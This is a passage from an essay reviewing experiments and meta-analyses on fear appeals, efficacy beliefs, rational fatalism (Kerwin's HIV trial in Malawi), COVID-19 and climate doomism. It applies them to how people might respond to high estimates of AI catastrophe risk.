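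The idea owes much to an experiment that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. They gave high-school students lectures on dental hygiene that differed in how frightening they were, and the mildest lecture changed the students' habits the most. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Some people stop paying attention, and some become hostile to the speaker, usually by rejecting the arguments. Others forget the message, lose interest in it or play down the threat.

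Later experiments gave the drive model little support. *Threat appeals in health communication* describes Higbee's review of the studies from 1953 to 1968. Higbee found that the data mostly didn't support a claim researchers often made, that very threatening messages made people defensive and so worked less well than milder ones. High-threat messages did better than low-threat ones, provided they came with specific instructions that were easy to carry out.

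In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed *protection motivation theory*, which gives the remedy as much weight as the threat. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer warnings, describes a recent version with two steps. People first appraise the threat, weighing its severity, their vulnerability and their fear against the rewards of not changing their behavior. They then appraise their ability to cope, weighing whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) against the drawbacks of acting. A smoker who fully accepts the risk of cancer can still keep smoking because, at the second step, she doubts that quitting would help after thirty years or that she could manage it.

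In Rogers's original version the main ingredients multiply:

motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

If an engineer's estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 95%, the formula makes the engineer's motivation 4.75 times as high, as long as belief in the remedy stays the same. If that belief falls to less than about a fifth of its earlier level, the engineer is less motivated than before. Rogers later added self-efficacy and dropped the simple multiplication, so these numbers are only an illustration. But the formula shows how a higher risk estimate could either motivate or discourage people, even if extreme fear has no special effect.

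### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model*, published in 1992, keeps Rogers's two appraisals and adds an account of people who feel threatened and see no way out. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) illustrates the model with a 25-minute musical performance that Roberto helped design for women in rural Bangladesh. It encourages those with breast problems to visit a local clinic for free cancer screening.

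Suppose a woman who has noticed a lump in her breast sees a frightening message about breast cancer. If she thinks she is unlikely to have cancer, or that cancer isn't serious, she feels no threat and has no reason to wonder whether screening works. Witte calls this *no response*.

Now suppose the performance convinces her that she may have cancer and that it could kill her. She is frightened, and she considers what the clinic could do. If she believes that early detection saves lives and that she can find the time to go, she focuses on the cancer and gets screened, a response called *danger control*.

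The same woman could be just as frightened but believe that screening makes no difference, or that she can't spare the time. She then sees nothing she can do about the cancer, so she may try to reduce her fear instead. She might avoid thinking about the performance, decide that the lump is nothing, or conclude that the performers are trying to manipulate her. This response is called *fear control*, and it makes her feel better without reducing the danger.

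Fear control differs from fatalism, although both can begin with the belief that the remedy won't work. A fatalist still thinks the danger is real, whereas a woman who has talked herself out of worrying about a lump does not, and would tell a researcher that her risk is low. An engineer who hears a 95% risk estimate and sees nothing useful to do might similarly decide that the speaker is a crank. A clinic's records would not distinguish a woman in denial from one who never felt threatened. Witte's model improved on earlier theories partly because it separates the two.

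According to the model, people switch to controlling the danger once their perceived efficacy exceeds their perceived threat. A stronger warning could therefore shift someone from controlling the danger to controlling their fear, even if their confidence in the remedy hasn't changed. But efficacy and threat have no common unit, so the model doesn't predict how strong a warning has to be to cause this shift. It can also explain almost any result after the fact, unless researchers measured what people believed about the remedy.

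Ferrara and colleagues describe a related framework, by Rimal and Real, that classifies people by their beliefs rather than messages by their content. It predicts that people who see a high risk and feel able to deal with it will be the most motivated to protect themselves, while those who see a high risk and feel helpless will avoid the subject. Rimal and others tested this in Malawi with two ways of preventing HIV, monogamy and condom use. Efficacy beliefs changed how perceived risk related to people's intention to stay monogamous, as the framework predicts, but not how it related to their intention to use condoms.

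### Atkinson's formula for achievement motivation

John Atkinson's formula for motivation comes from a 1957 theory of achievement that says nothing about frightening messages. It is relevant here because it predicts the most motivation at even odds. If P is a person's chance of succeeding at a task, then

motivation to succeed = M × P × (1 − P)

where M is how strongly that person wants to achieve things in general. The factor P is there because people prefer tasks they can do. The factor (1 − P) represents pride, since succeeding at something difficult is more satisfying. Nobody boasts about tying their shoes. The product is largest when P is 0.5.

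In one study, Atkinson and George Litwin let students choose how far to stand from the peg in a game of ring toss. Students with a strong need for achievement and little test anxiety tended to choose middle distances, where the throw was neither easy nor hopeless.

Atkinson's formula has the same shape as s(1 − s), the slope of the logistic success curve, but its 1 − P is how proud a person would be to succeed, while 1 − s is the chance that extra help is needed. Humanity's survival isn't worth less when it is likely, so pride is no reason to think that work achieves most at moderate risk. Pride might still explain why some people find a 50% risk more motivating than a 95% one.

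Even that depends on which task the person has in mind, because P is the chance of succeeding at one's own task. For a single researcher who hopes to avert catastrophe, P is tiny whatever their P(doom). If the task is to finish a paper or get a clause into a bill, P could be close to one half even for a researcher who expects catastrophe. A pessimist could therefore stay motivated by concentrating on tasks like these.

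Atkinson also allowed for people who fear failure more than they want success. For them the formula is reversed. Even odds are the most unpleasant, because it is embarrassing to fail at a task they could well have managed. They should prefer tasks that are very easy, or so hard that nobody would blame them for failing. Anyone who uses Atkinson to argue that moderate estimates motivate people best is assuming an audience that wants success more than it fears failure.

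### How well frightening messages work on average

Psychologists have pooled the results of fear-appeal experiments in several *meta-analyses*. These analyses usually report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A d of 0 means the message had no effect on average, and a negative d means it backfired. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that about 62% of the people who saw the message scored above the average of those who didn't.

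*Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, is the largest meta-analysis. They searched for studies up to February 2015 and pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each comparison was between the group that saw the most frightening message and a group that saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The outcome was an average of whatever attitudes, intentions and behaviours the original researchers had measured.

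The average effect was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35, so frightening people moved them modestly in the intended direction. Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, told PsyPost in *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* that the effect was small and that fear appeals were no panacea. She also said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. That seems too high, because an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds by only about 1.7 under the team's own conversion formula.

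Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire on average, and found none. The closest was a group of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. The average effect there was −0.11, well within the range of chance. Some individual experiments did backfire. Among people committed to drunk driving, for example, warnings that mentioned death moved attitudes more than a full standard deviation in the wrong direction in two samples and hardly at all in a third. Because results varied a great deal between studies, some fear appeals may really fail even though the average effect is positive.

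The average also includes effects on attitudes and intentions, not just behaviour. In about four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by timing, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. Messages that stressed only a threat's severity improved attitudes and intentions, but the estimate for behaviour was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed behaviour.

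Messages about dangerous driving can make people very afraid and still achieve little. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on threatening road-safety messages and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing such a message and feeling afraid, which is very large for psychology. But in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, driving-safety messages had an average effect of 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

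More recent research on vaccines has similar gaps. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, mostly from 2020 to 2024, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to seek information or talk to others. Only one of the 54 articles measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a tetanus flipchart with or without frightening material, and vaccination rates in the two groups were equal within the margin of error.

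### Whether fear works without a remedy

Witte's model predicts that fear helps only people who believe in the remedy. Witte and Mike Allen published an early test of this in 2000, a meta-analysis of 96 studies. They compared the model with a simpler additive one, in which threat and efficacy each help separately. The additive model predicts that a message with high threat and low efficacy will do better than one low in both, while Witte's model predicts that it will do no better. Both models roughly fitted the data, but the additive one fitted better. Stronger fear appeals produced more denial and avoidance, especially when the message gave little reason for confidence in the remedy, so part of the process Witte described does seem to occur.

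Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished two versions of the claim that fear appeals need a statement of efficacy. The strong version is that a fear appeal without one backfires, and the weak version is that it works less well or not at all. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included such a statement, for example that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV, and 0.21 in the 154 samples whose messages did not. This supports the weak version and counts against the strong one. It also suggests that fear has some effect even when a message does nothing to build confidence in the remedy.

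Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more restrictive conclusion. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, tested every combination of the two, and measured behaviour, which left six studies. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71). They advise against using threats unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

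Peters explains the reasoning on the blog Sciencer (2016). A warning about undercooked chicken works because cooking it for longer is easy. A warning about smoking reaches people who already want to quit but doubt that they can. Told that they are destroying themselves, they protect their self-image by bringing up a grandmother who has smoked two packs a day for forty years and is still healthy. Peters argues that earlier meta-analyses reached mixed results because they included studies that could not test the theory.

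Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. But a message without one can reach readers who already trust the remedy, as most people do with seat belts. These readers' responses to a warning don't show that fear works on people who think nothing will help. The six experiments that Peters and colleagues used come closer to testing that because they deliberately varied efficacy.

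The 92 samples and 154 others that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared could have differed in subject, audience and decade as well as in efficacy statements. The factorial experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. But there were only six of them, and failing to detect an effect of threat under low efficacy doesn't mean that the effect is zero. Peters and colleagues also looked only at behaviour, which is harder to change than the attitudes and intentions that make up much of the larger analysis.

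Some experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' list measured a threat's effect at two levels of efficacy. The table shows five of them. A positive number means the threat moved people towards the recommended action.

| Recommended action | Effect of threat, low or no efficacy message | Effect of threat, high efficacy message | People in each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22 |
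| Using condoms | −0.19 | 0.76 | 30 |
| Examining one's breasts for lumps | −0.19 | 0.10 | 55 |
| Quitting smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 | about 280 |
| Exercising | 1.42 | 1.22 | 40 |

Most of these experiments are so small that the negative numbers could easily be due to chance. In the much larger smoking experiment, the threat had a large effect when paired with a reassuring message and almost none without one. That fits Peters and colleagues' result better than it fits the idea that warnings that offer no hope backfire. The exercise experiment is a clear exception, perhaps because few people need convincing that exercise is good for them or that they could do some.

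Researchers on both sides agree that fear works better when people believe in the remedy. They disagree about whether a warning helps slightly, does nothing or does harm when people don't. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Peters and colleagues argued that confronting people emotionally with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only in "specific, rare circumstances". "Rare" seems too strong, given a positive average across 248 samples. But the evidence that fear works is weakest for people who see no way out, and they are the listeners who matter most when someone announces a very high P(doom).

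### Which kind of efficacy matters

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any statement that the remedy works or that the reader can carry it out as an efficacy statement. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022). They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, using only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.31.

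Only information that the remedy works (response efficacy) made a clear difference. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 with this information and 0.18 without it. Telling people that they were capable of the action (self-efficacy) made almost no difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without). Perceived tractability is much closer to response efficacy than to self-efficacy, so this is some of the best evidence in the health literature that perceived tractability matters for motivation.

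Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at a smaller set of 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who saw the frightening version, adding efficacy information had an effect of 0.79, much larger than the typical effect of adding fear and close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour. Explaining what would help someone who is already frightened therefore seems to have more effect than most warnings do. The effect was about the same whether messages covered only response efficacy (0.73) or self-efficacy as well (0.81).

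Self-efficacy may still matter, since only one of the 84 manuscripts varied it independently of response efficacy. Another meta-analysis, by Sheeran and colleagues in 2014, suggests that it does. They grouped experiments by whether people's beliefs had changed, whatever the message said. Interventions that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38 compared with those that didn't raise it, while those that raised both kinds of efficacy had an effect of 0.98 compared with those that raised neither. A possible explanation is that confidence in one's ability helps, but a sentence like "you can do this" seldom produces it.

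Bigsby and Albarracín also separated messages that leave out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it, which earlier researchers had usually treated as the same. Frightening messages that questioned the remedy had a positive average effect of 0.23, although they might be expected to discourage people the most. This result comes from only 17 comparisons, and Bigsby and Albarracín treat it with caution. They suggest that the frightening messages may have been more persuasive than the control messages in other ways, or that any mention of efficacy leads people to think about what they could do. There are few comparisons partly because many researchers consider it unethical to tell people that they can't protect themselves.

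### The inverted U within one person

Comparisons between people have given little support to the drive model's main prediction, that too much fear persuades less than a moderate amount. A fair test needs at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, because researchers may differ in what they call "moderate" or "high". Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that met this requirement. The difference between the highest and middle levels was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They conclude that raising fear beyond a moderate level neither increases nor reduces persuasion, but the interval is also consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm from extreme fear.

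*Threat appeals and persuasion* (2016), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, distinguishes two inverted-U hypotheses about fear that earlier studies had treated as one. The usual one compares people, and predicts that the most frightened will change less than the moderately frightened. The other follows fear within one person, which might rise as the threat becomes clear and then fall. An experiment on flossing supported the second hypothesis. People whose fear rose to a peak and then fell became more inclined to floss, while a flatter pattern of fear didn't predict any change.

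Drive theory offers an explanation. If fear is unpleasant, advice that relieves it is rewarding, and people become attached to that advice. The fall in fear would then matter as much as the rise. Somebody frightened by gum disease can easily get relief by flossing. A warning that ends without any such advice raises the listener's fear but doesn't relieve it.

The result comes from a single experiment on a minor threat and concerns how a feeling changes over time, not whether a 95% risk persuades people less than a 60% one. The feelings a message produces may also matter less than beliefs about the remedy. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 study of college students, found that students' perceptions of the vaccine predicted their intention to get it better than their emotional responses did.

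### How far health messages resemble warnings of catastrophe

Almost all of these experiments offer people an effective step they can take for themselves. A woman who attends screening gets most of the benefit, whether or not her neighbours go. Individuals can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe in this way. An engineer who moves into safety research shares any benefit with everyone alive and has only a small chance of changing the outcome.

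The few results on less personal problems are not encouraging. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues report a higher average of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.45. Both averages come from about a dozen samples, and the two teams drew on many of the same studies, so more evidence is needed on environmental messages specifically.

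Response efficacy also leaves out some drawbacks of acting. Ferrara and colleagues begin their chapter with a pregnant woman in rural Namibia who said she would rather her baby die than take a drug that prevents HIV transmission. She feared that taking it would make her and her child outcasts, though she could get the drug and had no fear of needles or hospitals. Ferrara, Witte and another colleague later interviewed 400 people in Namibia and extended Witte's model to include stigma and collective efficacy, which matter more when a problem needs many people to act.

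The experiments are also a poor guide to how people respond to a numerical risk estimate. Tannenbaum and colleagues classified 125 samples as testing messages that varied only how severe the threat seemed, and 20 as testing messages that varied only how susceptible people seemed. Messages that stress susceptibility don't necessarily state a higher risk. In an experiment on breast cancer by Siero and colleagues, which also varied severity, women in both susceptibility groups read that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease. The high-susceptibility version added that every woman might get it, including the reader, which made the risk seem more personal without changing the stated probability of about 7%.

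Finally, a well-designed health experiment varies threat and efficacy separately. Researchers can tell a smoker that her risk of cancer is high without implying anything about whether quitting would help. If quitting removes a fixed share of the risk, a higher risk makes quitting more valuable. With P(doom), the threat is harder to separate from the efficacy of the remedy, since a 95% estimate that already allows for future prevention work is also a prediction that most of this work will fail. Listeners then hear both that the threat is enormous and that the remedy is weak, and factorial experiments on flossing or condoms can't show which of the two they respond to.

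## Experiments that told people how large a risk was

Most health experiments make a message more frightening without changing the probability it states. In a few, researchers instead told people that a risk was larger or smaller than they had believed, which is much closer to hearing a P(doom) from a trusted speaker. Some people took more care when they thought the risk was higher, and others took less. A simple economic model shows when taking less care is reasonable.

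### The model of rational fatalism

Suppose that each exposure to a virus infects a person with probability q, and that the infection is permanent. After n exposures, the chance that the person has escaped so far is (1 − q)^n. One more exposure does harm only if they have escaped, so it adds

q(1 − q)^n

to their chance of infection. A higher q makes the next exposure more dangerous, but it also makes it more likely that the person already has the virus and has nothing left to protect. The table shows the result for someone with ten past exposures, in percentage points.

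| Chance of infection per exposure | Added by an eleventh exposure | Added by all eleven together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 43 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 69 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 91 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 99.95 |

The danger of the eleventh exposure peaks when q is one in eleven, or about 9%. Above that threshold, a higher risk reduces the benefit of caution. The threshold falls as the number of exposures grows. In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, the economist Jason Kerwin (2022) uses a smooth version of the formula, in which the threshold is 63% for one exposure and 22% for four.

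Future exposures can have the same effect as past ones if the person can't avoid them, for example because condoms sometimes break. A negative HIV test rules out past infection but doesn't reduce the risk from future exposures. As the last column of the table shows, somebody who could avoid all eleven exposures would have more reason to do so the higher the risk was. Rational fatalism therefore requires both a high risk and danger that is mostly unavoidable.

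People can become fatalistic even if they do this arithmetic incorrectly. In an earlier version of the paper, Kerwin (2018) shows that any sensible way of adding up risks produces a threshold, as long as the total can't exceed 100%. This applies only to conditions that people either have or don't have, can't reverse, and can't immediately detect. Kerwin suggests that exposure to cancer-causing chemicals might qualify.

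### Kerwin's trial in Malawi

Malawi was a good place to test the model because people there greatly overestimate how easily HIV spreads. The true risk from one unprotected sex act with an infected partner is about one in a thousand, and roughly 10% over a year of regular sex. Kerwin's control group estimated, on average, 74% for a single act and 91% for a year. A secondary-school textbook mentioned the transmission rate only once, through the story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

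In 2012, Kerwin's interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults in 70 villages in the south of the country. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, they ended the interview by telling people the 10% annual figure. They went back one to four months later and found 1,292 of the respondents. To measure sexual activity, they took each person through the previous seven days and recorded every sex act.

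The information lowered people's estimates of the risk, both from a single act and over a year, by nearly 40 percentage points, which still left them much too high. About 39% of those who heard the figure said at first they didn't believe it, but their estimates fell substantially too. On average, people who received the information had 11% more sex than the control group. That is about one additional act every six weeks, according to Kerwin's summary for the World Bank, *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?* Doing more of something when it seems safer is an ordinary response that economists call *risk compensation*.

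Kerwin then divided people into ten equal groups by how risky they had originally thought sex was. In the nine lower groups, the information either increased sexual activity or had no distinguishable effect, with an average increase of 15%. In the top group, it reduced sexual activity by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week. These people had initially thought that one unprotected act with a random attractive local person would very probably infect them. In Kerwin's model, they had considered themselves doomed, and the lower figure gave them a reason to be careful.

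Changes in HIV testing fit this explanation. Someone who is sure of being infected has little to learn from a test, and people in the top group who didn't receive the information were less likely than others to report having been tested. The information raised the top group's reported testing rate by about 25 percentage points. The true increase may be smaller, since people in this district report far more tests than official records show.

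The reversal is statistically strong (p = 0.001), but it is based on only 112 people. Between the two surveys, members of the top group went from 1.9 to 2.6 sex acts a week in the control villages and from 1.7 to 0.9 in the villages that received the information. Almost half of the difference therefore comes from an increase among people who did not receive the information. Kerwin sees that increase as a further sign of fatalism, but in so small a group it could also be partly chance. At the start, 91% of the group's members in the control villages were married, compared with 72% in the other villages. Adjusting for this and other differences made the estimated effect larger.

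Another weakness is that the reversal depends on how Kerwin measured beliefs. Kerwin multiplied the perceived chance of catching HIV from one act with an infected partner by the perceived share of attractive local people who had it. When Kerwin ranked people by the first belief alone, the fatalistic pattern disappeared. This may be because nearly half the sample thought a single exposure was certain to infect them, but many of those people had no reason to feel doomed because they also thought few of their potential partners had HIV. Kerwin had also chosen the combined measure in a 2012 paper, before running the trial, rather than picking it afterwards to produce the result.

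The model also poorly predicts where the reversal happens. People's behaviour changed abruptly at a perceived risk above 80% per act. If they had been using the formula, the change would have been gradual and would have started at a much lower risk. Kerwin suggests that they may instead have used a rule of thumb in which a person is safe up to some amount of exposure and certain to be infected beyond it. If so, fatalism would be rarer than the model implies but would set in more suddenly.

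### How the 2018 and 2022 versions differ

Both versions analyse the same trial, so the later one is not a replication. The 2018 version reports its main result as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in sexual activity when perceived risk rises by 1%. The average was about −0.6, but it ranged from −2.3 for people with the lowest initial risk beliefs to 2.9 for those with the highest. For the most fatalistic people, a 10% increase in perceived risk would mean about 29% more sex. The 2022 version mainly compares people who did and didn't receive the information within each of the ten groups. In both versions, the effect reverses among people with the highest initial risk beliefs.

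The explanation for the reversal is less consistent across the two analyses. In 2018, Kerwin found that the reversal was stronger among people who thought they might already have HIV (p = 0.096), and presented this as support for the model. The 2022 analysis found no clear difference between these people and others (p = 0.307), and concluded that fatalism came mostly from future exposures that people felt they couldn't avoid. It did find a stronger reversal among people who had been more sexually active before the trial, as the model predicts, but this comparison also splits a group of 112.

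Both versions cite a study by Erick Gong in urban Kenya that gives some independent support to the idea that people stop being careful once they think they are infected. People surprised to test positive for HIV took more sexual risks afterwards, and those surprised to test negative took fewer. But they had learned whether they were infected, not how large a risk was.

The main limitation of Kerwin's trial for understanding high estimates is that it only lowered people's estimates. Under the model, raising an estimate would have the opposite effect and push some people into fatalism. Kerwin acknowledges in the 2018 version that real people might not respond so symmetrically, and that a direct test might be unethical because it would require misleading people about HIV. That version's modest practical advice is that prevention campaigns should make clear that the transmission rate is below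 100%, which would mostly affect people who had thought infection was certain.

### Good news about survival

Another trial in Malawi could be read as evidence that hope makes people more careful. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, studied 1,481 rural adults aged 45 and over. In 2017, these adults put their chance of living another five years at 67% on average, while life tables suggested 83% to 87%.

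In about half the villages, chosen at random, people watched three short videos in which actors explained that Malawians were living longer, thanks to better food, health care and HIV treatment. They then saw a chart showing how many out of ten people of their age and sex would probably still be alive in five and ten years. A year later, 6.4% of them had several sexual partners and didn't use condoms, compared with 7.6% of the control group, and 36.1% had abstained from sex for a year, compared with 33.3%. People may not report their sex lives honestly, but pregnancies and births also fell in the villages that received the information.

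Ciancio and colleagues had expected good news might work by making people expect to live longer. A person who expects to die soon of something else has less reason to avoid HIV, just as preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. But people's expectations of their own survival didn't change, either two weeks after the videos or a year later. They became more optimistic only about the survival of other people, including those with HIV.

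That optimism had an unwelcome implication. If people with HIV live longer, more of one's potential partners have it. People who had seen the videos gave a higher probability of catching HIV from having several partners, although the videos never mentioned this. Ciancio and colleagues conclude that this increase in perceived risk was probably the main reason for the change in behaviour. The trial is therefore better evidence that a higher perceived risk encourages caution than that hope does. (A later follow-up of a 2017 mortality-information trial in the same long-running study also looked at vaccination. Weeks (2024), in *Correcting Pessimistic Mortality Beliefs May Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy, Malawi Study Shows*, presents it as evidence that such information can help public health campaigns years afterwards.)

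Ciancio and colleagues also cite a study by Pascaline Dupas in which teenagers learned how the risk of HIV varies with a partner's age. Unprotected sex and pregnancies fell among these teenagers. Teenagers can respond to this information by choosing different partners instead of giving up sex, and a high risk figure is easier to act on when there is a safer alternative like this.

In both Malawian trials, people who learned one figure changed their minds about others. Kerwin's respondents heard only how easily HIV spreads between partners, but they also lowered their estimates of how many people had it. Similarly, someone who hears a P(doom) of 95% may revise their view of how competent AI companies are, how much safety research has achieved and whether governments will act, even if the speaker mentions none of these. An experimenter who changes only the number therefore can't assume that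 perceived tractability has stayed the same.

### Conflicting evidence from COVID-19

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a higher risk figure. The researchers recruited 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and randomly assigned some to see the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was and others to see the lower end. Thinking the virus was more infectious made people less willing to practise social distancing.

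This looks like fatalism, but it doesn't confirm Kerwin's model because, as Kerwin points out, the experiment didn't find the predicted difference between people with high and low initial beliefs. In the Malawian trial, a small minority behaved fatalistically and everyone else behaved conventionally. If the COVID-19 response was not concentrated among people who already thought the virus extremely infectious, something other than the threshold may explain it, such as discouragement. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a study of attitudes to restrictions in China, reports that Akesson and colleagues also found that more fatalistic people were less hopeful and optimistic. The COVID-19 experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, so it can't establish that anyone actually went out more.

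In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) tested messages about whether the pandemic could be stopped, not how infectious the virus was. According to a summary in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, a study of people in Switzerland and Israel, people became more fatalistic after a message that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good. They became less fatalistic after an optimistic message stressing that such efforts worked and that people were in it together. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that more fatalistic people were also less inclined to support precautions, but this correlation doesn't establish that either message changed anyone's support.

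Surveys mostly suggest the opposite of what the infectiousness experiment found. *Perceived risk of infection and death from COVID-19 among community members*, a study in low- and middle-income countries, cites research in which people who thought their risk of infection was higher took more precautions, and a study linking perceived risk to willingness to be vaccinated. The relation between fear and fatalism seems to vary by country. In *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, people in Switzerland who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more fatalistic, while in Israel the two were unrelated.

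These correlations are weak evidence of how a higher estimate affects people. Cautious people may pay more attention to bad news, and people who take precautions may lower their own risk and know it. Kerwin's experiment showed that lowering people's estimates of HIV risk led them to have more sex on average. Yet within the control group, people who thought HIV was riskier had more sex, which on its own would suggest widespread fatalism. The correlation may arise because people who have more sex look for information about HIV, and most of what they find exaggerates the risk.

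The surveys and the experiments may also be measuring different beliefs. Someone can rate their risk of COVID-19 as high because they think they will catch it unless they are careful, which is a reason to stay at home, or because they think everyone will catch it eventually, which is an excuse not to. A high P(doom) is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that catastrophe is likely unless people act or that it is likely whatever they do.

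### From infections to shared catastrophes

An AI catastrophe resembles HIV infection in that it either happens or doesn't, and might be impossible to reverse. But a person can have HIV without knowing it, whereas we know that human extinction hasn't happened. Past exposures can make safety work seem pointless only to someone who believes that people have already made a fatal mistake that nobody can undo. Otherwise, rational fatalism about AI has to come from future dangers that the person can't prevent.

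Suppose that eleven companies are each building a dangerous AI system, that each system is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and that an engineer can make one of them safe. If the other ten systems together carry a 20% risk, the engineer's work prevents about 1.8 percentage points of risk. If they carry a 60% risk, it prevents 3.5 points, close to the maximum. At 95% it prevents 1.3 points, and at 99% only 0.4. This calculation uses the formula for infections, with companies in place of exposures. It gives little support to fatalism about most high estimates, because an engineer told 95% could still prevent almost three-quarters as much risk as one told 20%.

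The example also shows that the best response to unavoidable danger may be to work on a different part of the problem. Making one company safe achieves little if the others are almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but an international agreement covering all eleven would be more valuable the higher the risk. A person who sees no point in technical work at one company could therefore have an unusually strong reason to campaign for such an agreement, if they thought it could succeed.

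The benefits also differ in scale. Reducing one's own risk by a twentieth of a percentage point may not be worth giving up a pleasure, but the same reduction in the risk of extinction would protect everyone alive.

But altruism doesn't always prevent fatalism. Kerwin extends the model to someone who knows they have HIV and wants to protect a partner. If they think each sex act is very likely to pass on the virus, they may conclude that the partner already has it and stop taking precautions, even though they care about the partner as much as before.

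## Experiments with alarming and hopeful climate messages

Climate change resembles an AI catastrophe more than HIV does, because nobody can escape it just by being careful. Researchers have also tested bleak and hopeful messages about it on tens of thousands of people. Unlike extinction, though, warming can be more or less severe, so a person who expects the world to miss its climate targets can still try to limit the damage.

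### The dispute over doomism

Critics use *doomism* both for the belief that climate action is pointless and for frightening forecasts in general, including many by people who want urgent action. Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* gives the best-known example, David Wallace-Wells's 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth*. Wallace-Wells warns of the suffering ahead if the world fails to act, but he does not claim that action is useless. The climate scientist Michael Mann has nonetheless argued that gloomy messages can demoralize the public into doing nothing.

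People on Mann's side worry mainly about helplessness. As Troy (2025) explains in *Can you picture it*, they think a message that only frightens people can make climate change look insurmountable, and that people who feel hopeless have little reason to cut emissions or prepare for the damage.

Others worry more that people who hear things are going well may become complacent. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) adds that threatening messages strongly motivate some kinds of pessimist. A person quoted by Grist appealed to honesty, finding it odd to expect huge changes from a movement "without ever really telling the public the truth".

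Both sides could be right, because a message can change how large people think the danger is and how much they think anyone can do about it. Experiments rarely separate these effects. Most vary a message's tone, whether it mentions solutions, or how much progress it reports. Few vary the probability that efforts to limit climate change will fail, which would be the closest equivalent of P(doom).

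### Dire messages and disbelief

In an influential 2009 paper, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole concluded that frightening climate images catch people's attention and make climate change seem important, but also tend to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Their evidence came largely from interviews and exercises in which people sorted pictures, so it shows how the images made people feel but gives little information about what they did afterwards.

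*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), which reports two experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a different reason that dire messages can fail. Many people believe that the world is fair, orderly and stable. A forecast of terrible suffering contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the forecast is wrong.

The first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Feinberg and Willer measured how sceptical the students were about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world. The students then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology for reducing emissions, with half assigned to each version. Association for Psychological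 Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science. Willer said that scarier messages made people committed to seeing the world as fair and stable more motivated to deny the threat.

The second experiment tested the explanation more directly. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled either sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail" or sentences like "Often, justice will not prevail", then answered questions about their scepticism. Feinberg and Willer concluded that a threat to just-world beliefs makes people doubt global warming and become less willing to counteract it. But the experiment changed what people were thinking about justice, not how gloomy the message was, and each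 group had only about 22 people.

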